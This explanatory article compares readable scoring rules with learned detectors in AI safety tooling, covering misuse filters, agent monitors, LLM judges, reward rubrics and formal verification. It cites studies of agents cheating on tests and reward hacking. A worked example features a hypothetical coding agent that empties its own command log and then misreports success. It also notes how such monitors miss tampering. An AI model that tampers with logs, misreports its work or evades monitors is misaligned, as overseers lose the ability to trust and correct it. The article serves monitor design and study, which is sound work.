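# Readable Scoring Rules and Learned Detectors in AI Safety Tooling

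## What a scoring rule is and where safety tools use one

A scoring rule is a function that takes a case, such as a text, a transcript of an AI agent's work or a patient's record, and returns a number or a verdict. Spam filters use scoring rules, and so do doctors who add up points to estimate a patient's risk of stroke. In AI safety, scoring rules help to decide whether a conversation with a chatbot is harmful, whether an agent cheated on a test, or which of two answers is better. (Statisticians use the similar phrase "proper scoring rule" for formulas that grade probability forecasts, which is a separate subject.)

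A readable rule is a scoring rule that a competent person can follow in full, from input to score. A learned detector is a scoring rule, usually a neural network, whose parameters were fitted to data in training and which is too large or complicated to follow. Safety tools use both kinds, sometimes within the same tool.

### Four uses

Misuse filters score the traffic between users and a model, and block or divert whatever scores as harmful. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* describes the filter the company built for its Claude models. A classifier that takes little compute screens every exchange, and a stronger one examines only those the first one flags. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that this system flagged 0.05% of live traffic in a trial run, against 0.38% for the previous generation. Developers sometimes loosen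 their filters because of the harm done by wrong blocks. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that Anthropic had cut the biology blocks on one model by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology.

Monitors of agents do a similar job on longer material. An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as by running commands on a computer, and a single session can contain hundreds of thousands of words. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes the Iris Cyber Probe, a monitor built for Reflection AI's language model Beam. The probe gives a harm score to every token (a word or piece of a word) as Beam reads and writes, so that an operator can step in before a harmful action is complete. The team trained it on 52,387 conversations,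 split into separately labeled chunks because a harmful request is often followed by a harmless refusal.

Graders in evaluations score what a model did on a test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how often models cheat on its cybersecurity tests using an LLM judge, which is a large language model (LLM) prompted to score or compare outputs. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that staff revised the judge several times to reduce false positives, then ran it on cheating they had found by hand to estimate how much it missed. They treat the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds. Public rankings also depend on graders. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security company Gray Swan's record of its own safety tests, lists the share of runs in which each agent cheated across 25 scenarios. The share was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 18.6% for Google's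 Gemini 4 Hydrogen. A grader that wrongly flagged 1% of honest runs would add about a percentage point to each figure, which is more than GPT-6.2 Astra's entire score.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives scores called rewards, and training changes the model to strengthen whatever behaviour scores well. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, distinguishes rule-based rewards, where a program checks whether the answer matches the expected one or the software tests pass, from model-based rewards, where a separate model trained on human preferences or labels scores the answer. A verifier is a rule or model that decides whether an answer is correct. NIST, the US standards institute, warns that developers must design training tasks carefully because a model can converge on an unintended solution that earns a high reward, which is called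 reward hacking.

Many tasks have no single correct answer for a program to check. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes how developers have turned to rubrics for these tasks. A rubric is a list of written criteria with points, which a person, a model or a program applies. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual formula. Desired properties carry positive weights and undesired ones negative weights. An answer earns the weight of each desired property it has and the absolute value of the weight of each undesired property it avoids. Its score is the total it earns divided by the sum of the absolute values of all the weights. For example, a rubric for medical answers might give 5 for the right diagnosis, 3 for advice on when to seek urgent care and −2 for recommending a dose without a warning. An answer with the right diagnosis, no advice on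 urgent care and no dose recommended without a warning scores (5 + 0 + 2) / 10 = 0.7.

Developers also mix these signals. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes training a model to predict how an agent's environment will respond. An LLM judge scores each prediction from 1 to 5 on five dimensions, verifier code marks some predictions right or wrong, and the reward weights the two nine to one. Monitors can also affect the reward. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes training in which a keyword detector or an LLM judge reads each attempt, and a flag lowers the attempt's score.

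### Origin and readability

A person, a fitting procedure or a language model can each produce both readable and unreadable scoring rules, so who or what made a rule doesn't determine whether people can follow it.

| Who made the rule | Readable | Not readable |
|---|---|---|
| People | A rule that flags any edit to a test file | A filter of several thousand handwritten patterns with exceptions that override one another |
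| A fitting procedure | A clinical risk score with regression weights rounded to whole points | The Iris Cyber Probe, with about 350,000 parameters |
| A language model | A 20-line program that checks an answer's format and arithmetic | A rubric that one language model writes and another applies |

The clinical score is the standard example of a rule that is both fitted and readable. A regression on patient records estimates a weight for each risk factor, and the designers round the weights to small whole numbers. Rounding can make the fit slightly worse, but it lets a nurse add up the score by hand.

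A hand-designed rule is one whose logic people wrote, whether or not it is easy to read. It can be unreadable simply because it is large, like the filter in the table. It can also be hard to read because a model carries out its individual steps. To label their training data, Alfano and colleagues wrote a fixed graph of questions about their cybersecurity policy and had a language model answer them for each chunk. When the model's answer was uncertain, the procedure used more specific questions or followed both branches, and it labeled a chunk only if every reachable endpoint gave the same label. A reader can follow the graph but can't see how the model arrived at each answer.

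Language models now write scoring rules as well. A judging program is ordinary code, often written once by a language model, that scores outputs without calling a model. If it is short, it is as readable as any other short program. Rubrics are less clear-cut. Cunningham and colleagues had language models write a rubric for each dangerous question in their tests, then used further model calls to decide which criteria an answer met. Anyone can read the criteria, but that decision happens inside a neural network. The same rubric could be a readable rule if a person or a simple program applied it.

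Readability in this sense is a property of the rule itself, which is why the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin distinguishes interpretable models from black boxes that someone explains afterwards. Readability also depends on the reader, since a rule about server commands may be clear to a systems administrator but not to a lawyer.

### One transcript, three scoring rules

To illustrate the differences, suppose a company runs a coding agent on its servers and wants to catch tampering with logs, the records of who did what on a machine. In one transcript, the agent's task is to repair a failing backup. At step 14 it stops the logging service. At step 15 it empties the file that records its own commands, and at step 16 it restarts the service and reports that the backup works.

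The company might begin with a points rule of three lines, and flag any transcript that scores 3 or more:

- Add 3 points if a command deletes, empties or overwrites a log file.
- Add 2 points if a command stops the logging service.
- Subtract 2 points if the task instructions ask for log clean-up.

The transcript scores 5. An auditor can see the conditions, the weights, the threshold and the two steps that earned the points. The auditor can also work out that the transcript would have scored 3, and still been flagged, if the instructions had asked for clean-up. An agent that altered a log through a script would score 0 if none of the listed commands appeared in the transcript. "Log file" has to mean a definite list of locations, and the auditor needs to read that list too.

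An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes each token. The method in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) is to run labelled texts through the model, collect the activations at a middle layer, train the classifier on them, and intervene whenever a score passes a threshold. The simplest version, the linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. On the log transcript, the score might stay near 0.02, rise to 0.55 at step 14, and reach 0.97 at step 15, above a threshold of 0.9.

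Here the auditor can see the curve, the threshold and thousands of weights, along with the training examples if the company shares them. Like the points rule, this detector compares a weighted sum with a cut-off, but its inputs are raw activations, which lack names such as "a command stops the logging service". Researchers try to supply names with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that re-expresses activations in terms of many learned directions, called SAE features. Each feature often gets a short description in words, which makes it possible to write Boolean rules over features.

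An LLM judge would receive the company's policy, the transcript and an instruction to return a number from 0 to 100. It might return 88 and a sentence saying that the agent emptied an audit log without permission. The auditor can read the policy, the prompt and that sentence, and can check that step 15 happened as described, but cannot inspect the computation that led from the transcript to 88. The sentence is further output from the same model and may not match that computation.

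*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways of detecting cheating by coding agents, which were given 154 hard programming problems in a workspace where cheating was easy. A simple rule flagged any edit to the test files. Held-out tests flagged solutions that passed the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. LLM judges read the problem and the final code. The edit rule flagged six cases in which Google's Gemini had solved the problem correctly but deleted the test script, apparently out of a trained habit of tidying up. The held-out tests flagged some honest solutions that had missed an edge case, and passed three of Claude's solutions that relied on shortcuts. The best judges made no errors on the clearly stated problems, while GPT-3.5, an older model, missed four cases of cheating and raised one false alarm. These counts are small, with only 12 true cases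 of cheating among the 308 submissions used to compare the judges. The researchers reviewed the flagged solutions by hand but only spot-checked the rest, so some cheating may have escaped all three methods.

### Measuring errors

Once a threshold turns scores into flags, three rates describe the errors. Recall is the share of bad cases that the rule flags. The false-positive rate is the share of good cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are bad. Precision also depends on how common bad cases are, and it falls sharply when they are rare.

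If 100 of 1,000,000 conversations are harmful, a filter with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% catches 90 of them and misses 10. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless conversations, so only 90 of its 10,089 flags are correct, a precision of about 0.9%. To reach 50% precision at the same recall, it could raise only 90 false alarms, or about one for every 11,000 harmless conversations. But on 1,000 test runs of which 100 involve cheating, the original filter produces 90 correct flags and 9 false ones, a precision of 91%.

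This arithmetic helps explain why developers build filters in two stages. A second classifier with the same error rates, applied only to the 10,089 flagged conversations, would catch 81 of the 90 harmful ones and raise about 100 false alarms, which lifts precision to roughly 45%. This assumes that the two classifiers err independently, but in practice they often fail on the same cases. In one version of the system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the first stage sent about 10% of traffic to the second. It could flag that much because a flag led only to further checking.

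AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a scoring rule's performance without fixing a threshold. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so it is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

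Because AUROC averages over all thresholds, it can hide a drop in performance at the strict thresholds a filter needs. *Latent Undertow* (2026) tested a linear probe for malicious prompts on text with ordinary typos, such as hitting a neighbouring key or typing a full stop instead of a question mark. AUROC fell by only 0.55 percentage points, but recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. For this reason, some researchers report a partial AUROC that covers only low false-positive rates. On a set of short cybersecurity requests, Alfano and colleagues found that their probe had a higher full AUROC than three LLM judges (0.962 against 0.948 to 0.957) but a lower partial AUROC for false-positive rates below 10% (0.867 against 0.877 to 0.893).

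A false-positive rate also depends on the traffic used to measure it. The same team set the Iris Cyber Probe's thresholds so that it would flag at most 5% of a difficult set of harmless sessions. It flagged 5.44% of similar test data, but only 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions.

A readable rule's accuracy loss is how much worse it performs, on one of these measures, than the best available learned detector on the same task. If the detector's recall is 95% at a false-positive rate of 1% and the readable rule's is 88% at the same rate, the accuracy loss is 7 percentage points of recall. The two might differ by much less in AUROC, so the figure means little without the measure and threshold used.

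### What an audit may ask for

In an audit, someone other than the builder checks what a scoring rule does and whether it should do that. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes oversight as auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Scoring rules can be used in all three activities, so an audit of a scoring rule checks one of the tools of oversight.

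To reproduce a score from a deterministic program, an auditor needs only the code and the case. A probe's score depends on the activations of one exact version of a model, which an outside auditor may be unable to run. Reproducing an LLM judge's score requires the prompt, the settings and the model version, and even then the judge's answers can vary between calls.

An auditor may also ask to trace a score to evidence. With the points rule, the auditor can trace it directly to steps 14 and 15. A probe that scores every token can show where in a transcript the alarm arose, but not what about those tokens caused it. A judge can quote the step it flagged, and the auditor can check that the quotation is accurate.

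Auditors may also want to predict the effect of changing the case (what if the agent had asked permission first?) or the rule (what if stopping the logging service earned 3 points?). With a short rule, they can work this out by hand. With a learned detector, they usually experiment by altering the transcript, scoring it again, and repeating this over many examples, as in the typing study. Experiments are useful for readable rules too, because an auditor can work out the score of any single transcript from the points rule but can't tell from the rule alone how many of next month's transcripts it will flag.

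Finally, an audit may need to settle a contested verdict. Someone may object that the facts are wrong, that the rule was misapplied, or that the rule itself is mistaken. In Gabor and colleagues' study, the dispute over deleted test scripts was about the rule itself. Gemini had deleted the scripts, and the edit rule counted any deletion as cheating. The researchers decided that tidying up after a correct solution was a lesser fault and moved it to a separate category. Disputes over an LLM judge tend to be about the wording of the policy and how to interpret the case. On problems with faulty tests, the same researchers marked some of GPT-5's verdicts as errors but conceded that nearly all of them could be reasonably defended.

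## The case for readable rules

The best-known argument for readable rules is Rudin (2018), *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin's examples are mostly courts, hospitals and power grids, but the practice Rudin criticizes is common in AI safety too. Developers deploy a model that nobody can follow, then add something to explain its outputs. Rudin wants them to build a model that people can follow in the first place. Such a model needs no separate explanation, because people can read the calculation that produces the score.

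Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. Even a three-line points rule is therefore a black box to outsiders until its owner publishes it.

### Explanations fitted after the fact

The explanations Rudin criticises are themselves models that researchers fit to a black box's outputs. If an explanation matched the black box exactly, the owner could use it instead. Any less exact explanation is wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the black box on 90% of cases misdescribes the other 10%, and a person who receives an explanation of one verdict can't tell which group that verdict falls into.

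A model built to explain a formula can match its outputs and still give the wrong reasons for them. COMPAS is a secret formula that American courts use to predict whether a person will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race had a weight in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history both correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can imitate a formula that uses only age and criminal history. The pattern ProPublica found may matter a great deal to defendants, but it could not establish how COMPAS calculates its scores.

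A monitor for log tampering could mislead its owners in the same way. Suppose a short rule, "flag any transcript that names the log folder", agrees with an activation probe on 95% of a company's transcripts. The probe might be responding to secretive wording, which occurs in most of the same transcripts. The company would find out only when the probe failed to flag an agent that emptied a log and openly reported it.

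Other explanations are accurate but leave out too much. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affected a classifier's output, but it doesn't show how the classifier used them. Rudin reproduces two maps for one photograph of a dog, one showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same.

Black-box scores also cause problems for the people who use them. A judge who knows something the score leaves out must decide how much to adjust for it. COMPAS doesn't consider how serious the current charge is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. With a points rule, the judge can see which facts are already counted. Long forms also lead to mistakes. COMPAS requires more than 130 answers, so if clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^130 ≈ 0.73). Typing errors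 matter less in AI evaluation, where software collects the inputs, but people who review flagged transcripts must also decide how much to adjust for what a score leaves out.

### The supposed trade-off with accuracy

Many developers accept these drawbacks because they believe black boxes predict better. Rudin calls it a myth that this is necessarily true for structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of people's ages and prior arrest counts. Once such data is well prepared, Rudin argues, neural networks and other complex methods often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of if-then rules.

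Much depends on how the data are prepared. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records, including free-text repair tickets and cable accounts from as far back as the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Larger gains came from interpreting the results, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data were generated, and then reworking the inputs. A benchmark that compares algorithms on a fixed data set misses these gains because it doesn't let researchers rework the data after interpreting the results.

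This is one project, and Rudin's wider evidence comes partly from personal experience. Rudin reports never having come across a high-stakes application that needs a black box, but lists applications in criminal justice, healthcare, energy and credit, where data often come in tables. Rudin grants that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, and responds with a broader idea of interpretability. One network classifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with learned prototypes, such as a typical sparrow's throat, and adding up the similarities. A person can follow the addition, but learned layers compute each similarity, so the network isn't a readable rule in the strict sense.

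Rudin also wants to shift the burden of proof onto those who use black boxes. One proposal would bar a black box from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The weaker proposal makes sense even if interpretable models often turn out to be less accurate, because the reports would show by how much.

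### Why a simple and accurate rule might exist

Rudin's claim about accuracy depends on the existence of simple, accurate rules. The argument for expecting such rules starts with the statistician Leo Breiman's observation that most data sets support many different models that predict about equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes.

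Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turned the observation into mathematics. Let F be a class of models, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth, and let L(f) be the average loss (a measure of error) of model f on the training data. If f* is the model with the lowest loss, the Rashomon set for a tolerance ε is

R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

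If the lowest loss is 0.30 and the tolerance is 0.02, the Rashomon set contains every model in the class with a loss of 0.32 or less. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that belongs to the set.

The argument then runs as follows.

1. Finite, noisy data can't single out one best model, so the Rashomon set of a flexible class is often large.
2. Inside the flexible class lies a simpler one. For example, the class of all weighted sums contains the class of points scores with a few whole-number weights.
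3. Assume that every model in the Rashomon set has a neighbour in the simpler class whose outputs differ from its own by at most δ.
4. Assume also that the loss is smooth, so that a change of δ in the outputs changes the loss by at most K × δ, for some constant K.
5. With K = 1 and δ = 0.01, any flexible model with a loss of 0.31 or less has a simple neighbour with a loss of 0.32 or less, so the neighbour belongs to the Rashomon set too.
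6. If the set has room for many flexible models that lie far apart, their simple neighbours are all different, and the set contains many simple models.

The assumption about neighbours already guarantees that the best flexible model has a simple neighbour with nearly the same loss, however small the Rashomon set is. The size of the set matters more when simple models are scattered thinly through the flexible class. Semenova and colleagues give an artificial example in which the simple models are a random sample from 100,000 flexible ones. If 1% of the flexible models are good, a sample of 526 gives at least a 99% chance that the best simple model is close to the best flexible one. If only 0.1% are good, the sample must contain 5,156. Points scores are not a random sample of flexible models, so on a real task they may all lie far from the good ones.

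Later work tried to explain why Rashomon sets are so often large. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, argue that noisier data lead to larger Rashomon ratios. When labels are noisy, complex models tend to do worse on data held back from training, so analysts choose a simpler class of models, and good models make up a larger share of it. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) concludes that a large Rashomon effect and a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity generally don't occur together.

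Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of the theorem's conditions are hard to check on real data. They suggest an indirect test, which *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) repeats as a rule of thumb. An analyst runs several unrelated methods, such as boosted trees, support vector machines, neural networks and logistic regression. If they all perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large, and a search for a simple model is probably worth the effort. The team also tested progressively larger, more complex classes of models on 52 public data sets. In every data set, the error of the best model first fell and then levelled off, while good models became a smaller share of the class.

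The argument has gaps that matter for safety tools. If the input is raw text, the simple class might consist of weighted sums of word counts, and no rule in that class closely matches a network that recognises a veiled threat. The argument also depends on noise in the labels. When labels have almost no noise, as when nearly everyone agrees on what a photograph shows, the data can rule out models that are even slightly worse than the best. A simple rule may still exist for such a task, but the argument is no reason to expect one.

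"Simple" in these theorems also means that a model comes from a smaller or less flexible class, so a short weighted sum of unnamed activations can be simple without being readable. Two models with nearly the same average loss can also differ greatly in usefulness when bad cases are rare. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful and the loss is the share of wrong verdicts, a rule that never flags anything is wrong only 0.1% of the time. At a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points, it belongs to the same Rashomon set as a perfect filter.

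In agent monitoring, the argument applies once someone has turned each transcript into meaningful conditions, such as whether a command stopped the logging service. It gives a reason to expect that a short rule can combine those conditions about as well as a network could, but not that the conditions capture everything that matters in the transcript.

### From equal weights to fitted points

The psychologist Robyn Dawes made the classic case that a crude sum can predict well in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). An improper linear model is a weighted sum whose weights have not been optimised, such as one that weights every factor equally. In one example, the graduate admissions committee's ratings of applicants at the University of Oregon had a correlation of only 0.19 with the faculty's later ratings of the same students. An equally weighted sum of test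 scores, undergraduate grades and the quality of the applicant's college had a correlation of 0.48. Regression weights had a correlation of 0.38 when checked on students outside the sample used to fit them. Regression can predict worse than equal weights when the sample is small because it fits chance patterns in the sample as well as real ones.

Arithmetic explains part of the result. If two factors are measured on the same scale and have a correlation of 0.5, a score that counts the first twice as heavily as the second has a correlation of 0.98 with a score that counts them equally, so the two scores rank people almost identically. Dawes's method still depends on expertise, because someone has to choose the factors and know whether each should raise or lower the score.

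People had been writing such scores by hand for decades. Rudin traces them to a 1928 model by the criminologist Ernest Burgess, which added points to a prisoner's predicted risk of violating parole if the prisoner was a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". A modern reader can object to those conditions without knowing any statistics.

The next step was to have a computer choose both the conditions and the points. The older shortcut of rounding regression weights can go wrong. Weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.6 round to 0, 0, 0 and 2, which throws away three conditions that were worth 1.2 between them. RiskSLIM, a method that Berk Ustun and Rudin developed, searches directly among whole-number weights. For n training cases it minimises

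(1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(b₀ + Σⱼ bⱼxᵢⱼ))) + λ × (number of non-zero bⱼ)

Here yᵢ is +1 for a bad case and −1 for a good one, xᵢⱼ is the value of condition j in case i, bⱼ is the points for that condition, and b₀ is a constant. The first term is the logistic loss, which is large when the score strongly favors the wrong label. The second adds λ for every condition the rule uses. If λ is 0.01, adding a condition reduces the total only if it lowers the average loss by more than 0.01. Limits on the points keep the arithmetic easy. In the experiments in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016), for instance, points could range only from −5 to 5.

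Suppose that a company labels 2,000 transcripts of its coding agent as tampering or honest, and has a program check 30 yes-or-no conditions in each. The method might return four of them, with a constant of −4:

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| A command deletes, empties or overwrites a log file | +3 |
| A command stops the logging service | +2 |
| The agent's final report never mentions logs | +1 |
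| The task instructions ask for log clean-up | −2 |

The estimated risk is 1 / (1 + exp(−(score − 4))), which the company can print as a second table:

| Score | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of tampering | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% |

The agent that repaired the backup in the earlier example would score 6, which corresponds to a risk of 88.1%. If its instructions had asked for clean-up, it would score 4, for a risk of 50%. In training, a tampering transcript with a score of 6 adds 0.13 to the total loss before averaging, while an honest one with the same score adds 2.13. The recidivism score that Rudin prints has the same form, with five conditions worth 1 or −1 point each.

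Finding the best table is hard because 30 conditions with 11 possible values for each weight give more than 10^31 combinations. But Rudin reports that specialised solvers can find the best table, or one close to it, within a few minutes for a moderate number of conditions. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) describes a 3.15-second search for a related kind of model, which adds up one simple curve for each factor. The data came from a competition whose organisers had thought that no interpretable model could be accurate on them.

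Solving the problem to proven optimality also helps in an audit. If a quick heuristic returns a poor rule, an auditor can't tell whether the search was bad or no good short rule exists. If the solver proves that no better rule exists within the limits, the remaining gap to a learned detector comes from those limits and the conditions available to the rule.

Developers can also change what the search optimises. *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems* (2015) introduced an earlier method that minimises the number of wrong verdicts instead of the logistic loss, which suits a rule that only gives a yes-or-no verdict. *Buffered AUC maximization for scoring systems via mixed-integer optimization* (2026) chooses the points to maximise a stand-in for AUROC, which suits a rule that ranks cases for human review. It also limits the number of questions someone has to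 answer.

### What a program allows

A points table written as a program has some practical advantages over a network. If the program uses no random numbers, clock or outside service, it returns the same score for the same transcript every time. A network with fixed weights should do the same in theory, but its scores may still differ slightly between runs. Computers round the results of additions, so the order of the additions matters, and graphics processors may change that order depending on how many requests they handle at once. These differences rarely matter unless a score is close to a threshold, where they can turn a pass into a fail that nobody can reproduce.

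Programs are also well suited to unit tests, which run one piece of code on a chosen input and check the output. The table above has four yes-or-no conditions, so a developer can test all 16 combinations. Testing whether each condition picks out the right commands is harder. Developers also test networks on chosen inputs, but a pass on one transcript gives little assurance about a slightly different one.

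When the company revises its rule, an auditor can compare the old and new versions line by line. If the only change lowers the threshold for a flag from 5 to 4, only transcripts that score exactly 4 get a different verdict. Retraining a probe can change all its weights at once, so the auditor has to test both versions to find out how their verdicts differ.

Developers can also fix one part of a readable rule without changing its scores on unrelated cases. If a folder of test logs causes false alarms, a developer can add a line that exempts it, and transcripts that don't involve the folder keep their scores. If a judging program favours long answers, a developer can change the line responsible. Developers usually fix a learned detector by adding corrected examples and retraining it, which may shift its scores on unrelated cases.

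Most of these advantages apply to any code, readable or not. A filter of several thousand handwritten patterns also gives repeatable scores, and its developers can test it and compare its versions. But the effects of an edit are harder to foresee in a larger program, because other lines may depend on the one that changed. If one of the program's conditions calls a language model, the advantages do not extend to that call.

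### Proofs about scoring programs

A formal proof covers every input of a stated kind, including those no one thought to test. The owner of a scoring program might want to prove that it always finishes and returns a number in the right range, that its score never depends on which company built the agent, or that adding a command that deletes a log never lowers the score. The last property is easy to prove for the points table, because an added command can only switch on the two conditions about commands, both of which add points, and it leaves the instructions and the final report unchanged. Researchers can prove some properties of small networks, typically that tiny changes to numerical inputs don't alter the verdict, but they have no practical way to prove what a large language model will do with every possible transcript.

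Proofs about larger programs used to take too much work for most projects. The usual example is seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, note that its proof took experts years. Language models are now reducing that work. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem.

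The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library large numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the team turned each test's expected result into a mathematical statement that the program will exit normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input under 64 megabytes. Claude wrote the proofs, a program called Rocq checked them, and the work took a few weeks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof and says Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

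The comparison with seL4 somewhat overstates what the new method proves. The seL4 proof shows that the code does what its specification requires, while the new method's proofs show only that programs don't crash under certain conditions. That is still useful for a monitor, because agents produce the text it reads, and a transcript that crashes the monitor may go unscored.

Nobody has to read 180 million lines of proof, because a program can check them. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, since the proof checker will reject it and make the model try again. The checker is a small program that people can examine closely. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues, 2026) describes using this division of labour to verify parts of a widely used compression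 library. Over 1,595 sessions, AI agents built the proofs, while people controlled the specifications and the formal model of the code.

Even with formal proofs, people have to read the definitions and theorem statements. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that these were harder to write than the proofs. Human auditors had to check every line of them against the original paper, and the team spent most of its time revising Claude's definitions until they were legible. Proofs reduce how much people must read, but they make the clarity of the rest more important.

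A checker can't detect a wrong specification. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, describe two ways a valid proof can mislead. First, the formal model may not match the real program. In one benchmark they cite, formal models written by leading AI systems scored near 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the actual code. Second, the theorem may not express what people intended. In another test, researchers gave an AI system a deliberately false step to formalise, that if 3^x = 5 then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the right answer is 45). The system declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable.

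A company could prove that its program flags every transcript in which an agent tampers with logs, but the proof would need a formal definition of tampering. If the definition lists three kinds of command, the theorem can be true while an agent alters the logs through a script that contains none of them. Programmers have precise, widely accepted definitions of crashes and memory errors. But a definition of "harmful" or "deceptive" precise enough to support a proof would itself be a scoring rule, and someone would have to decide whether it was the right one.

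## The case for learned detectors judged by their measured performance

A company that can't define "harmful" precisely enough for a proof can still collect examples of harmful and harmless conversations, train a detector on them, and measure how often it errs on new ones. Defenders of learned detectors argue, against Rudin, that a low measured error rate is reason enough for users to trust a detector, even if no one can follow its calculations.

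### The argument from medicine

The philosopher Alex John London made this argument about medicine in 2019. London accepts that experts in some fields, such as structural engineering, should be able to explain their decisions. Engineers know their materials and can calculate how a bridge will behave under load, so a sound explanation of the design is good evidence that the bridge will stand. Doctors know much less about the systems they treat. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood.

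Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible from patients with breast cancer, because their theory of the disease implied that this would make it less likely to return. A series of clinical trials later showed that the theory was false. London concludes that careful testing is a better basis for trust than an explanation when causal knowledge is patchy. London also calls a blanket preference for simple models a "lethal prejudice", because a less accurate model leaves more patients undiagnosed.

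Safety filtering resembles medicine more than bridge building, because nobody has a theory that predicts what the next harmful request will look like. As in medicine, people are harmed when a detector is weak. In the earlier example, the learned detector had a recall of 95% and the readable rule 88%, so the rule would let through 12 of every 100 harmful conversations and the learned detector 5.

London's position requires rigorous testing. In one well-known case, a neural network ranked pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra care lowered their death rate. The researchers chose a less accurate model in which they could correct the weight for asthma. London replies that the network's ranking was right about who dies under current practice, and misleading only as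 a guide to who needs treatment. The remedy is to specify the decision, test the system on that decision, and use the system only for that purpose. London also asks for tests on data from varied settings, trials against existing practice, and regular checks after deployment.

The comparison with drugs is weaker when it comes to measuring outcomes. A drug trial can count deaths, which are rarely in dispute, but whether a conversation is harmful depends on a policy and on the people or models that apply it. A detector can therefore do well on a test by reproducing their mistakes.

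### What people want from readability

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Krishnan questions whether there is a black box problem at all. Krishnan objects that words such as "interpretable" have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that it is unclear what an interpretation should provide. Pedeferri's summary, also titled *Against Interpretability* (2021), quotes Krishnan's comparison to asking someone why they gave an answer and being told how their neurons are firing. The reply might accurately describe the causes, but it would not justify the answer.

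These objections have less force against a readable rule as defined earlier, meaning one that a competent person can follow from input to score. That definition is fairly precise, and in a good points rule the steps are also reasons for the score. For example, "the agent emptied a log file" explains the 3 points and helps to justify them.

Krishnan's other, stronger argument is that people usually want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as justification or non-discrimination, and that there may be other ways to get it. For example, a company worried that its monitor is harsher on agents from rival developers can swap the developers' names in 1,000 transcripts and compare the scores. This test works for any scoring rule, but it settles the question only for transcripts like those 1,000. With the three-line points rule, the company could skip the test, because anyone reading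 the rule can see that it ignores names in every possible transcript.

### Conditions for deployment

If good test results are not enough by themselves, what else does a detector need? Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, start from the way societies license surgeons. Nobody asks for a theory of a surgeon's thinking. Hospitals and regulators rely on exams, supervised practice, records of outcomes, liability, and the power to withdraw a licence. The team derives six conditions for an AI system, and applied to the monitor for log tampering they might look like this:

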